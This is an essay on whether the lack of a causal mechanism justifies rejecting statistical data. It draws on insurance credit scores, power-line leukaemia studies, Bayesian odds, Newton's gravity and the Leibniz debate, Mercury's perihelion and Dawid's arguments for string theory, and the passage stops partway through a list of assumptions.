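# Can the lack of a causal theory justify rejecting statistical data? The role of mechanism in scientific evidence

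## What is being rejected: the data, the association or the causal claim

Researchers often discover that two things go together before anyone can explain why. People often reply that such a finding, say a correlation between a habit and a disease or a difference between two groups, proves nothing because no theory explains it. Others answer that a measurement stands whether or not anyone can explain it.

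A dispute over American car insurance shows how much the reply can cover. Insurers used scores computed from customers' credit histories to predict claims and set premiums. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2007), the US consumer-protection agency, studied the practice and concluded that the scores were effective predictors of the claims customers would file. It also found that African-Americans and Hispanics tended to have lower scores than non-Hispanic whites and Asians, and so probably paid relatively more. The Consumer Federation of America (2007), an advocacy group, attacked the study. It complained of handpicked data, referred to an "alleged connection" for which the Commission had found "no explanation", and warned that insurers who need not demonstrate a meaningful connection could just as well set prices by hair colour.

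These are four objections, and it takes different evidence to support each of them.

The complaint about handpicked data concerns the measurements, which are the recorded scores and claims. To reject measurements, a critic has to find a problem with how they were produced, such as a faulty instrument, missing records or an interested party influencing which files were chosen. The lack of an explanation is not a problem of that kind. If 500 out of 10,000 drivers with low scores filed a claim, that count is correct whether or not anyone can explain it.

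Calling the connection "alleged" puts the association in doubt. An association, or correlation, is a statistical dependence between two variables, whatever produces it. In *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, Williamson (2019) distinguishes an observed correlation, which is present in the data, from a genuine one, which is present in the population the data come from. Accurate records can still mislead about the population if the sample is small or unrepresentative, in which case the remedy is a larger or better sample.

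A causal claim is the claim that changing one thing would change another. Successfully predicting insurance claims from credit history does not show whether a driver who repaired a bad history would go on to file fewer. The FTC's full report discussed the correlation between credit history and risk in one part and the "potential causal link" in another. In *The environment and disease* (1965), the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill held that the decisive question for preventive medicine was whether changing some feature of the environment would alter the frequency of an illness. How the change did so was a further question, which might require a great deal of research.

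The remark about hair colour is about how the scores are used. A person can accept that the scores predict claims and still think it unfair to base prices on them. People also act on associations whose cause nobody knows. An insurer who wants only to forecast claims needs the association to last until next year, while a government that wants to reduce accidents needs to know what would change if it intervened. The cause still matters somewhat to the insurer, since an association that nobody understands may vanish without warning when conditions change. Williamson likewise distinguishes establishing a causal claim from acting on it as a precaution, which can make sense when the action has few drawbacks or when doing nothing could lead to serious harm.

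### What can produce an association

Suppose the measurements are accurate and two variables, A and B, are associated in the data. Williamson lists thirteen possible explanations, including that A causes B. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list. Most of the entries fall into seven categories.

| Source of the association | Example | Would a fresh, unbiased sample show it too? |
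| --- | --- | --- |
| Causation: A changes B | Heavy rain and flooded cellars | Yes |
| Reverse causation: B changes A | Low cholesterol and higher mortality, in so far as diseases such as cancer lower cholesterol | Yes |
| Confounding: a third factor (a confounder) influences both | Children who sleep with a light on and later short sight: short-sighted parents more often leave the light on, and their children tend to be short-sighted anyway | Yes |
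| Selection: entry into the sample depends on both variables | A college admits people for either grades or sport, so its best athletes have weaker grades than its other students | No |
| Chance | A run of heads in a few tosses of a fair coin | No |
| Selective analysis: someone tries many comparisons and reports the hit | A football team's results that "predict" elections | No |
| Meaning or logic: A and B overlap by definition | "Consumption" and "phthisis", two old names for tuberculosis | Yes |

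The effect of selective analysis is easy to underestimate. A researcher who tests twenty independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The football pattern linked US presidential elections to the last home game that Washington's team played before each one. It held for seventeen elections in a row, from 1936 to 2000, then failed in 2004. The probability of matching seventeen elections by coin toss is about 1 in 131,000, but sports records contain a huge number of possible patterns, and people noticed this one because it fitted.

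Showing that A has no route to B rules out one explanation in the table, that A causes B. The other explanations remain, and several of them produce associations that will recur in the next sample. For example, the link between night lights and short sight does not disappear just because the lights are harmless.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), followed this pattern when it assessed mobile phones. Williamson recounts that the largest study had found a correlation between the heaviest phone use and certain cancers, and that another large study, from Sweden, had a similar result. The agency judged the evidence for a mechanism to be weak. It considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, and it neither established causation nor ruled it out. It still accepted that the studies had found correlations, and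 the weak evidence for a mechanism affected only how it explained them.

### What a mechanism is

A mechanism is the organised set of parts and activities through which a cause produces its effect. For example, the heart pumps blood because of how its chambers and valves are arranged and move. In *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine*, the philosophers of medicine Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018) also count as a mechanism a process that runs along a path through space and time, such as a drug molecule's course through the bloodstream. Mechanisms can be social as well as biological. In either case, these philosophers require evidence that the parts exist and act as described, without which a description of a mechanism is a "just-so story".

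Researchers can have good reason to believe that some mechanism exists well before they know its details. A randomised trial assigns people to treatments at random, which makes confounding unlikely. If the treated group in a large, well-run trial does better, something about the treatment probably made the difference, even if nobody knows how the treatment works.

A mechanism can also be explained at several levels. Lowering a patient's blood pressure makes a vessel less likely to tear, which explains how the treatment could prevent some strokes. Someone can then ask how vessel walls tear and get an answer about cells, and then one about molecules. Buis and van Roosmalen (2021) point out in *Turtles all the way down* that this series ends at fundamental laws of physics for which nobody has a deeper explanation. So anyone who demands a mechanism has to say what level of explanation would be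 enough.

### Three meanings of "there is no mechanism"

Sometimes the mechanism is unknown, but nothing shows that the effect could not occur. Paracetamol comes close to this. People take tens of billions of doses a year, and good evidence supports its use for acute pain and fever, yet its mechanism "remains incompletely defined", according to Nicolas, Leoni and colleagues (2026), in *Paracetamol*. Researchers once proposed that the drug blocks a special enzyme, COX-3, but later studies largely failed to confirm that this matters in humans. The current account involves several pathways in the central nervous system and no single confirmed target. Although the mechanism had been unclear all along, confidence in the drug for low back pain fell mainly after a large randomised trial in which it worked no better than a placebo.

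In other cases, studies that would probably have detected a mechanism have not found one. The usual example is the magnetic fields around power lines and household wiring. *A pooled analysis of magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia* (2000) combined individual records from nine studies. Among children whose homes had fields below 0.4 microtesla, 3,203 had leukaemia and 10,338 did not, or one child with leukaemia for every 3.2 without. At 0.4 microtesla or more, several times the level in an average home, 44 had leukaemia and 62 did not, or one for every 1.4. The estimated relative risk was 2.00, with an uncertainty range of 1.27 to 3.13.

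In *Electromagnetic fields and public health* (2007), WHO's experts accepted that the pattern was consistent across the pooled studies but declined to call it causal. Animal studies had been largely negative, and there was no accepted biophysical mechanism by which such weak fields could contribute to cancer. Selection bias was also a concern. For instance, if families near power lines were less willing to enrol a healthy child than a sick one, the comparison group would contain too few exposed children and the fields would look dangerous. The experts still allowed that builders and manufacturers might explore cheap ways of reducing exposure, so they thought the finding could be used without accepting the causal claim.

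The search for a mechanism has still not succeeded, and *Causes of Childhood Cancer*, a 2025 review, describes none. Meanwhile, the association has weakened. *Pooled analysis of recent studies of magnetic fields and childhood leukemia* (2021) combined 24,994 cases and 30,769 controls from four newer studies and found an odds ratio of 1.01 at the same threshold, practically no difference. Better methods, chance or a real decline over time could each explain the change. Whatever the explanation, the doubt about the association came from new measurements, since there was no known mechanism in 2000 either, when the association looked solid.

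A kind of mechanism is ruled out when a well-supported theory implies that no mechanism of that kind exists. For example, a homeopathic remedy labelled "30C" has been diluted to one part in a hundred, thirty times over, which comes to one part in 10<sup>60</sup>. A mole of a substance, typically tens or hundreds of grams, contains about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> molecules, so the bottle almost certainly contains none of the original substance. Chemistry therefore excludes any mechanism in which those molecules act on the patient. It does not exclude other kinds of mechanism, and attention and expectation could still make a person feel better after visiting a homeopath.

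People can disagree about whether a mechanism has been ruled out or is only unknown. Biophysicists and engineers often treated a mechanism for the findings on power lines as ruled out, arguing that the findings had to be wrong because they contradicted well-established results in their own fields. The WHO experts allowed for "a biological mechanism that is as yet unknown".

### How a missing mechanism changes the odds

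David Savitz, an epidemiologist who had worked on one of the early power-line studies, objected to the biophysicists' reasoning. In *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality* (2021), he argues that a study cannot logically be wrong *because* other fields contradict it. If the association was spurious, the fault lay in the studies themselves, in who took part or how the researchers measured exposure. Savitz adds that a study is no more valid when laboratory work supports it and no less valid without that support.

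That seems right about where an error has to be. It leaves open how strongly one should suspect an error in the first place, and here outside knowledge does count. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, keeps the two matters apart. In its odds form it reads:

**posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor**

The prior odds compare how probable a hypothesis and its rival are before the new data come in. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under the hypothesis than under the rival. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, which compare the two hypotheses once the data are in. With H for the hypothesis, not-H for its rival and D for the data:

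P(H | D) / P(not-H | D) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(D | H) / P(D | not-H)]

Suppose a study yields a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of the claim that A causes B. If the claim looked as likely as not beforehand, the prior odds were 1 to 1 and the posterior odds are 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent. If the prior odds were 1 to 10,000, the posterior odds are 1 to 500, a probability of about 0.2 per cent. A reader who ends at 0.2 per cent has not rejected the data, because the same data multiply the odds by 20 in both cases. Three more independent studies of the same strength would bring that reader to odds of 16 to 1, provided the studies do not share some error, which would limit how much each new one can add.

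A missing mechanism affects the prior odds of the causal claim, but it doesn't change the data, such as the number of children with leukaemia. If A causes B, some mechanism normally connects them, so anything that makes such a mechanism less likely also makes the causal claim less likely. How much less likely depends on what "no mechanism" means. Suppose a search had an 80 per cent chance of finding the mechanism if the causal claim were true, and no chance if it were false. If that search fails, the odds of the claim drop to a fifth of what they were. If the search had only a 5 per cent chance of finding a real mechanism, its failure would leave the odds at 95 per cent of their former value. If nobody has looked, there is no failed search to lower the odds, but the claim also lacks the support that, as Buis and van Roosmalen note, a known or plausible mechanism would have given it. A theory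 that rules the mechanism out can make the odds very low, depending on how confident one can be in the theory and in its application to the case.

How strongly data support a causal claim also depends on the rival explanation. In the pooled analysis of 2000, the probability of so large an excess by chance alone was about 0.002. That is evidence against chance but not against selection bias, which could produce the same excess. If a causal explanation and one based on confounding predict exactly the same figures, the Bayes factor between them is 1, no matter how many people took part. The same data can therefore make an association nearly certain while leaving the causal claim about as probable as before. Mechanistic studies can help here because they test for the steps through which a cause is supposed to act, which the rival explanations do not predict.

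None of this settles how low the prior odds should be when a mechanism is merely unknown. Buis and van Roosmalen quote Hill's warning that what is biologically plausible "depends upon the biological knowledge of the day", and add that demanding plausibility works against new associations, where epidemiology may have most to contribute. Parkkinen and colleagues agree that association studies can sometimes establish a cause without detailed knowledge of the mechanism, but they think the studies are rarely numerous, large and consistent enough. The disagreement is now between Evidential Pluralism, on which establishing a causal claim normally requires establishing both an association and a mechanism that accounts for it, and the black-box stance, on which association studies alone can justify the claim while the mechanism stays unknown.

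## Gravity: a law accepted without a mechanism

Isaac Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687, in the *Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*, usually called the *Principia*. According to the theory, any two bodies attract each other with a force that depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and on the distance r between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

In Newton's law of gravitation, G is a constant, and doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to a quarter. Newton could use the law to calculate the motions of planets, moons and comets and account for the tides, but he could not explain how the Sun acts on the Earth across 150 million kilometres of apparently empty space. Some of his most able contemporaries thought this was a serious defect. Physicists still came to accept the law, two centuries before anyone had a good explanation of how gravity works. How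 far this supports the black-box stance depends on exactly what they accepted.

### From orbits to a force

Newton began with regularities that astronomers had already measured. Johannes Kepler had found that the square of a planet's period, the time it takes to orbit the Sun, is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Book III of Newton's *Principia* lists the periods and distances. Jupiter's period of 4,332.514 days is 11.86 times the Earth's 365.2565 days, and 11.86 squared is 140.7. Kepler put Jupiter's distance at 5.1965 times the Earth's, and 5.1965 cubed is 140.3.

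So far this is only an association between two variables. To get from there to a force, Newton used the principle that a body left to itself moves in a straight line. A planet that circles the Sun must therefore be accelerating towards it all the time. For a circle of radius r and a period T, the acceleration is

a = 4π²r / T²

If T² grows in proportion to r³, then a is proportional to r/r³, which is 1/r². The pull towards the Sun must weaken with the square of the distance.

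The Moon test connected this pull with ordinary weight. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre, while a stone on the ground is one radius away. If the same inverse-square force acts on both, the Moon's acceleration should be 60 × 60 = 3,600 times smaller than the stone's:

9.8 / 3,600 = 0.00272 m/s²

The Moon's orbit gives a second figure, which does not depend on any falling stone. Sixty Earth radii is about 3.82 × 10<sup>8</sup> metres, and the Moon takes 27 days, 7 hours and 43 minutes to go round, or 2.36 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds:

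a = 4π² × (3.82 × 10<sup>8</sup>) / (2.36 × 10<sup>6</sup>)² = 0.00271 m/s²

Newton calculated that the Moon, if something stopped it in its orbit, would fall about 15 1/12 Paris feet (4.9 metres) towards the Earth in the first minute. At the Earth's surface the force would be 3,600 times stronger, so a body there should fall the same distance in one second. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens had already used the swing of pendulums in Paris to work out the actual distance, which differed from Newton's figure by less than a line (a twelfth of an inch).

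That agreement is closer than it should be. *Newton's two 'Moon-tests'* gets 15.009 feet from Newton's own inputs. Newton had also added a small correction for the Sun's pull on the Moon, which was twice the value he later gave in the same book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. Without any correction, the two figures still agree to within about 0.6 per cent. If the two forces were unrelated, and the lunar figure were equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twice the surface value, the chance of so close a match would be about 0.6 per cent, which gives a Bayes factor of roughly 170 in favour of a single force.

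Newton had another argument for a single force. If weight were a separate force from the one that holds the Moon in orbit, both would act on a falling stone, and it would drop about 30 feet in the first second, twice the observed distance.

Newton knew that his starting points were only approximately true. Planets disturb one another, so none follows Kepler's rules exactly. His fourth rule of reasoning was to treat a law drawn from observation as exact, or very nearly so, until other observations showed exceptions, even if people could imagine rival hypotheses. As the same encyclopedia entry explains, this made every deviation informative. If the law was right, each discrepancy had to come from some further force, which astronomers could look for.

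### The demand for a push

Many natural philosophers of the time followed René Descartes in holding that matter moves only when other matter pushes it. Huygens explained gravity this way in his *Discours de la cause de la pesanteur* (1690), reprinted in the *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XXI. Cosmologie* (1944). He supposed that a very fine fluid moves rapidly round the Earth in all directions. The fluid tends to fly outwards, as a stone in a sling does, and so forces down any body that does not share its motion.

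He used an experiment to show that this could work. He put crushed sealing wax in a cylindrical vessel of water, eight or ten inches across, closed it with a glass lid and set it turning on a table. At first the wax moved to the rim. When the water was turning too, he stopped the table suddenly. The water kept circling, but the wax lost most of its motion through contact with the bottom and rushed to the centre in a heap.

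The experiment showed that a circling fluid can drive things inwards, but not that such a fluid surrounds the Earth. Since a piece of lead weighs the same inside a sealed glass vessel as outside it, the fluid had to pass freely through glass and metal. To produce the weights we observe, it would also have to circle at nearly 8 kilometres a second, about seventeen times as fast as the equator turns. The explanation was still a just-so story by the standard of Parkkinen and colleagues, because nobody had independent evidence that its parts existed.

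The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz still preferred it to Newton's theory. He wrote to Huygens, in a letter printed in the *Oeuvres complètes. Tome IX. Correspondance 1685-1690*, that he admired many things in Newton's book, but that gravity in it seemed to be some incorporeal and inexplicable power.

Leibniz developed the charge in a letter that a London weekly printed in 1712. Newton copied long passages of it into a draft reply, which The Newton Project has published. Leibniz distinguished two meanings of calling gravity an "occult quality", a hidden power known only by its effects. The first was that bodies fall because of some mechanism not yet known, which he thought reasonable. The second was that there is no mechanism, only a basic property of matter or a decree of God. In that case, he thought, not even an angel could explain gravity, and God would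 have to keep the planets in their orbits by a perpetual miracle.

He repeated the charge in 1716 in the *Exchange of papers between Leibniz and Clarke*, a debate with Newton's friend Samuel Clarke. A circling body needs something to keep it from flying off in a straight line. Leibniz argued that if nothing in the nature of bodies can hold it, its motion is a "perpetual miracle".

Leibniz could therefore accept an unknown mechanism, but he thought attraction with nothing in between was impossible, because only something touching a body can change its motion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophy*, he held that we know this principle before we do any research in physics. But it was an assumption about what bodies are like, and no experiment had excluded other kinds of influence. Had it been well supported, it would have ruled out unmediated attraction,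 as chemistry rules out an effect of molecules that are no longer in the bottle.

Even so, Leibniz did not reject Newton's astronomy. In 1693 he wrote to Newton that he was inclined to think a moving fluid caused the orbits, and added that this "would not at all detract from the value and truth of your discovery".

### What Newton and his allies replied

In an unpublished draft of 1712, Newton says that he and his followers have shown that gravity exists and produces the motions of the heavens, and that they leave its cause to anyone who can find it, "whether mechanically or otherwise". He adds that nobody had explained mechanically why bodies take up space or resist being moved, yet nobody called those properties miracles. *Gravity, Occult Qualities, and Newton's Ontology of Powers* traces this reply to one of his early manuscripts and finds it perceptive, since the mechanical philosophers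 explained everything by matter and motion but had no explanation of either.

I think this is a good answer to anyone who demands that every explanation have a further explanation, but it does not show that gravity has none.

Newton's best reply is his comparison with a clock. Someone who knows how the wheels of a clock drive one another understands the clock, even without knowing why the weight that powers it falls. Similarly, one can understand how muscles move bones without knowing what makes the muscles contract. Buis and van Roosmalen make the same point about levels of explanation in medicine. Gravity explains why the Moon stays in its orbit, even if nobody knows what causes gravity.

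The best-known reply is in the *General Scholium*, which Newton added to the *Principia* in 1713. He wrote that he had not been able to discover the cause of gravity from the phenomena, and added, "I frame no hypotheses" (*hypotheses non fingo*). It was enough, he said, that gravity really existed and acted according to the laws he had given. According to the Stanford entry on his philosophy, Newton meant that he lacked the evidence to describe the cause, and he had no objection to others looking for such evidence. People sometimes read the passage more broadly, as a refusal to speculate at all or as a claim that the cause does not matter.

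Newton did know that the cause of gravity had to reach the centres of the Sun and planets without losing strength, and that it had to act on the quantity of matter in a body, not on its surface as a push does. He also showed that the usual mechanical explanation, a whirlpool of fluid that carries the planets round, fitted the observations badly. To match the way a single planet changes speed along its orbit, the time a part of the whirlpool took to go round would have to grow as r², where r is its distance from the Sun. To match the periods of different planets, it would have to grow as r<sup>3/2</sup>. Comets also cross the solar system in all directions, with no whirlpool sweeping them along. The whirlpool theory therefore fitted the data worse than Newton's theory, even though it offered a mechanism and his did not.

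Roger Cotes, who edited the 1713 edition, replied in his preface that a cause is occult if its existence has been imagined but not proved. Observation had shown that gravity exists, so he argued that the fluid whirlpools were the occult cause instead.

This works if "occult" means hidden or unproved, but it does not fully answer Leibniz, who thought attraction without any intermediary made no sense. The observations showed that bodies accelerate towards one another by a definite rule, but could not show that nothing passes between them. Cotes himself went further than the observations when he classed gravity with extension and impenetrability as a primary quality of matter, whereas Newton declined to call gravity essential to bodies.

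Clarke was closer to Newton's position. He asked Leibniz whether failing to find the cause of an effect made the effect any less true. He also agreed that it would be a contradiction for one body to attract another without any means, but he allowed that the means might be invisible and not mechanical.

Newton had told the theologian Richard Bentley something similar in the 1690s. In one letter, which Merz (1906) quotes, he wrote, "The cause of gravity is what I do not pretend to know". In another he called it a great absurdity that one body could act on another through a vacuum with nothing to convey the force. Later, in his *Opticks*, he suggested that a thin medium, the aether, might fill space and be denser further from large bodies, so that it pressed things towards them. He put this forward as a question for research because he had no independent evidence that the aether existed.

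### Where the doubt was reasonable

Huygens's case shows most clearly what a missing mechanism could and could not call into question. The editors' introduction to his *Discours* describes how, after reading the *Principia*, he gave up the whirlpools that were supposed to carry the planets and accepted that a pull towards the Sun, weakening with the square of the distance, accounts for the shape of their orbits.

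Huygens did not accept that every particle of matter attracts every other, because he could not see how this could happen mechanically. In a letter of about 1690, printed in the *Oeuvres complètes. Tome IX. Correspondance 1685-1690* (1901), he called the principle of attraction absurd and was surprised that Newton had based so many difficult calculations on it.

This was a doubt about an inference that went beyond the planetary data. The orbits show a pull towards large bodies, but they do not directly show that this pull is the sum of small pulls from every grain inside them. Newton's argument that the Sun and Jupiter attract each other also had a gap, which Cotes pointed out to him while they were preparing the second edition. If an unseen medium pushes Jupiter inwards, the reaction might fall on the medium and not on the Sun.

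The two views implied different shapes for the Earth. A spinning planet bulges at the equator, and the size of the bulge depends on how gravity acts inside it. Newton, who assumed a uniform Earth whose particles all attract one another, calculated that the Earth's radius was about 1 part in 230 shorter at the poles than at the equator. Huygens, who assumed a constant pull towards the centre, got about 1 part in 578. French expeditions went to Lapland and Peru in the 1730s to measure the Earth's curvature. The modern value, about 1 in 298, agrees with universal attraction once one allows for the Earth's denser interior, which the French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut worked out how to do in 1743. Physicists thus used measurement to answer a question raised by Huygens's objection, without learning how attraction works.

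### Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds

A planet's orbit is an ellipse, and its point closest to the Sun is the perihelion. If the only force on the planet were the Sun's pull, and it followed the inverse-square law exactly, the perihelion would always lie in the same direction. If the force instead weakened with distance r as 1/r<sup>2+δ</sup>, a nearly circular orbit would turn by about 180 × δ degrees on each circuit. Newton knew this, and he regarded the fact that the planets' orbits hardly turned as the most accurate proof that the exponent was 2.

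The Moon's orbit turns by about three degrees a month, and Newton could derive only about half of that from the Sun's pull. In 1747 Clairaut proposed adding a term to the law of gravity to make up the difference. Two years later he found that his approximation had been too crude, and with a fuller calculation he derived the whole motion from the original law.

Mercury's orbit was harder to explain. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier compared the planet's calculated path with records of when it had crossed the face of the Sun. The pull of the other planets left about 38 arcseconds a century of the perihelion's motion unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 43. Modern values put the perihelion's motion at about 575 arcseconds a century relative to the stars, of which the other planets account for about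 532. At 43 arcseconds a century, the orbit would take about three million years to rotate once.

Astronomers checked the measurement, accepted it, and looked for a cause. Le Verrier had good reason to expect a planet. Thirteen years earlier he had explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by an unseen planet further out, and an observatory in Berlin had found Neptune within a degree of his predicted position. He now proposed one or more bodies inside Mercury's orbit. A French country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier took it for the missing planet, which became known as Vulcan.

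Two observers thought they had seen Vulcan during the solar eclipse of 1878, but others could not confirm it. Astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California photographed the sky around the Sun at the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908 and found nothing large enough to cause the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

The other possibility was that the law was slightly wrong. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall noted that an exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2 would give Mercury's extra motion. This figure follows from the rule Newton had used. Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds a century is about 0.104 arcseconds per orbit, and dividing that by 180 degrees gives 0.00000016. Because Hall had chosen the exponent to fit Mercury's motion, the fit was not evidence for it. The exponent would also have changed the Moon's motion, and more exact calculations for the Moon soon ruled it out.

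Albert Einstein found the explanation in November 1915, in his new theory of gravity, general relativity. The theory implies an extra advance on each orbit of

Δφ = 6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

Here M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury, GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres, a is 57.9 million kilometres and e is 0.206. The result is 5.02 × 10<sup>-7</sup> radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds, per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century. Nothing in the formula could be adjusted to fit, since G, M, c and the orbit's size and shape all came from other measurements.

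The figure had remained unexplained for 56 years. An astronomer who rejected it because it had no known cause would have rejected some of the best evidence for the theory that replaced Newton's.

### What general relativity explains

In general relativity, matter and energy curve spacetime, which is the three dimensions of space combined with time. Objects that nothing pushes follow the straightest possible paths through curved spacetime. The Moon stays near the Earth because the Earth curves the spacetime the Moon travels through. We can use Einstein's equation to calculate how much curvature matter and energy produce, and how a change in one place spreads to the next.

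General relativity provides a mechanism in the sense that it adds intermediate steps. If the Sun's mass suddenly moved, the Earth's path would change only after the disturbance had crossed the space between them, which would take about eight minutes at the speed of light. In 2017 detectors picked up gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars, and a burst of gamma rays from the same event arrived 1.7 seconds later, after a journey of some 130 million years. The speed of gravity therefore differs from that of light by no more than a few parts in 10<sup>15</sup>.

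Newton and Leibniz were thus both right to expect something between the Sun and the Earth. That something is spacetime, not the particles pushing the planets that Leibniz demanded. Whether it is a mechanism depends partly on whether one counts spacetime as a part that acts and is acted upon.

The evidence for the theory has become very precise:

| Test | What the theory implies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
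| MICROSCOPE satellite, final results 2022 | Different materials fall at the same rate | Titanium and platinum agreed to within a few parts in 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Double pulsar, 16 years of timing, 2021 | Two orbiting neutron stars lose energy as gravitational waves at a calculable rate | Agreement to about 0.013 per cent |
| Black-hole merger GW250114, 2025 | The total surface area of the black holes cannot shrink when they merge | It grew from about 240,000 to about 400,000 square kilometres |

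The merger produced the clearest gravitational-wave signal recorded up to then, and the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA teams were 99.999 per cent confident that the area had grown.

General relativity doesn't explain why matter curves spacetime, or why it does so by the amount that Einstein's equation gives. Like Newton's law in 1700, the equation accounts for a great deal, but physicists have no established explanation for why it holds. The theory also breaks down at the centres of black holes, where it implies infinite curvature, and no tested theory combines it with quantum mechanics.

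Astronomers face Le Verrier's choice again because the outer stars of galaxies orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most researchers infer unseen matter, as Le Verrier did when he predicted Neptune. A minority would change the law of gravity, which is how Mercury's orbit was eventually explained.

Newton's readers had good reason to accept the inverse-square law without knowing its cause. It agreed with measurements of stones, moons, planets and comets to within small fractions, and when it failed, astronomers could state the size of the error and investigate it. None of that evidence favoured any particular account of the cause. Huygens's fluid, Newton's aether and the planet Vulcan were reasonable guesses that turned out to be wrong. No confounder could plausibly have produced such exact agreement in so many unrelated cases, an advantage that few associations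 in medicine or social science share. Anyone defending an unexplained association, including a difference between human groups, can cite gravity to argue that the association may be real, but not to support a claim about its cause.

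## String theory: an explanation without data

Newton had precise data about gravity but no account of how it works. String theory offers an account of where gravity comes from and would combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, but no experiment has yet confirmed a prediction that distinguishes it from other theories. Many physicists trust it anyway, and the philosopher Richard Dawid, who began his career as a physicist, argues that they can have good reasons to.

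### What the theory proposes

Particle physics treats an electron or a quark as a point. In string theory each is a tiny strand or loop of energy, and the way it vibrates determines which particle it appears to be. One vibration of a loop has the properties physicists expect of a graviton, the hypothetical particle that would carry gravity. The theory requires ten dimensions of space and time. We see only four, so theorists suppose that the other six are curled up too tightly to detect.

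In *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, Wolchover (2026) traces string theory to 1968, when the Italian physicist Gabriele Veneziano found a formula for collisions between hadrons, the family of particles that includes protons. Other physicists realised that the formula describes vibrating strings. Hadrons turned out to consist of quarks, but theorists kept the mathematics and applied it to all particles.

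Two calculations won many physicists over to string theory. In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that certain inconsistencies, which threaten any theory whose particles differ from their mirror images, cancel out in string theory. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used the theory to work out the entropy of an idealised black hole by counting the ways its parts could be arranged. They got the formula that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had derived from thermodynamics in the 1970s. Nobody had designed string theory to produce this formula, but the result matched another calculation rather than an observation, since nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole.

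### Why nobody has tested it

Strings would be roughly 10<sup>-33</sup> centimetres long. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science*, the relevant distances are about 10<sup>16</sup> times smaller than those the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, can resolve. Probing smaller distances requires higher energies, and nobody knows how to build a machine that would reach the energies needed.

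The theory also allows too many possible universes. The six extra dimensions can curl up in at least 10<sup>500</sup> ways, each of which would give a universe different properties. Theorists can't tell which one is ours, so they can't, for example, calculate the electron's mass and compare it with the measured value.

Some observations could still count against the theory. *How to Falsify String Theory at a Collider* (Baumgart, Christeas and colleagues, 2024) describes one, based on how particles group into families under the weak nuclear force. Every known string model that reproduces the familiar particles has only small families. Finding a new family of five or more, with no other new particles alongside it, would rule out all of these models. The paper's analysis of existing LHC searches shows that such particles would have to be heavier than about 700 GeV, or about 750 times the mass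 of a proton. A family of five that made up the universe's dark matter would need a mass of about 14,000 GeV, which is beyond the LHC's reach.

They call it a conjecture that string theory can never produce such a family. Finding the particles would count against string theory, but failing to find them gives it hardly any support, because most other theories don't imply them either.

### Dawid's three arguments

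In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) uses "confirmation" in the Bayesian sense, in which an observation confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability at all. For Dawid, this is the probability that the theory is viable, meaning that its predictions would agree with all the data anyone could collect within some range, such as up to a certain energy. He thinks observations about the research itself can raise this probability, and he gives three arguments.

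The no-alternatives argument is that physicists have searched long and hard for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one. The meta-inductive argument is that earlier theories physicists trusted for similar reasons tended to pass their tests later. The third argument is that string theory has explained things it was not built to explain, such as the entropy of black holes.

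All three support the same intermediate claim, that few possible theories could provide the needed explanation. If only a handful exist, a long search will probably turn up no others, the theories physicists do find will often be right, and each will have to solve several problems at once.

Dawid concedes that none of the arguments is strong on its own. Physicists may have found no alternative because they aren't clever enough. The track record counts against this, since physicists who regularly overlooked better theories would not have been right so often. But the record is relevant only if string theory resembles the earlier successes, and string theory is much harder and less well understood than they were. Dawid answers that the unexpected explanations show physicists understand the subject well enough for the comparison to hold.

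His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles can have mass. Physicists had trusted it since the 1980s, largely because they knew of no other way to account for the data, and in 2012 they found the Higgs boson at the LHC. He does not give the same weight to a theory's beauty or a famous physicist's gut feeling. Nobody can measure these, and no observation links them to success.

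### The no-alternatives argument step by step

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search for alternatives can raise the probability of a theory H. They use four variables:

- T: H is empirically adequate, which means that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- F: scientists have looked for an alternative to H and not found one.
- Y: the number of alternatives that satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions.
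- D: the difficulty of the problem, including the limits of the scientists' abilities and tools.

H does not predict F, since string theory implies nothing about what physicists will manage to invent. F is connected to H only through Y, the number of alternatives that exist. The failed search is evidence about Y, and Y affects how likely H is to be right. The proof needs five assumptions.

1. For anyone who already knew the number of alternatives, the failed search would reveal nothing more about whether H is adequate.
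2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. Having more alternatives never makes the search more likely to fail, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely to fail.
4. Having more alternatives never makes H more likely to be adequate.
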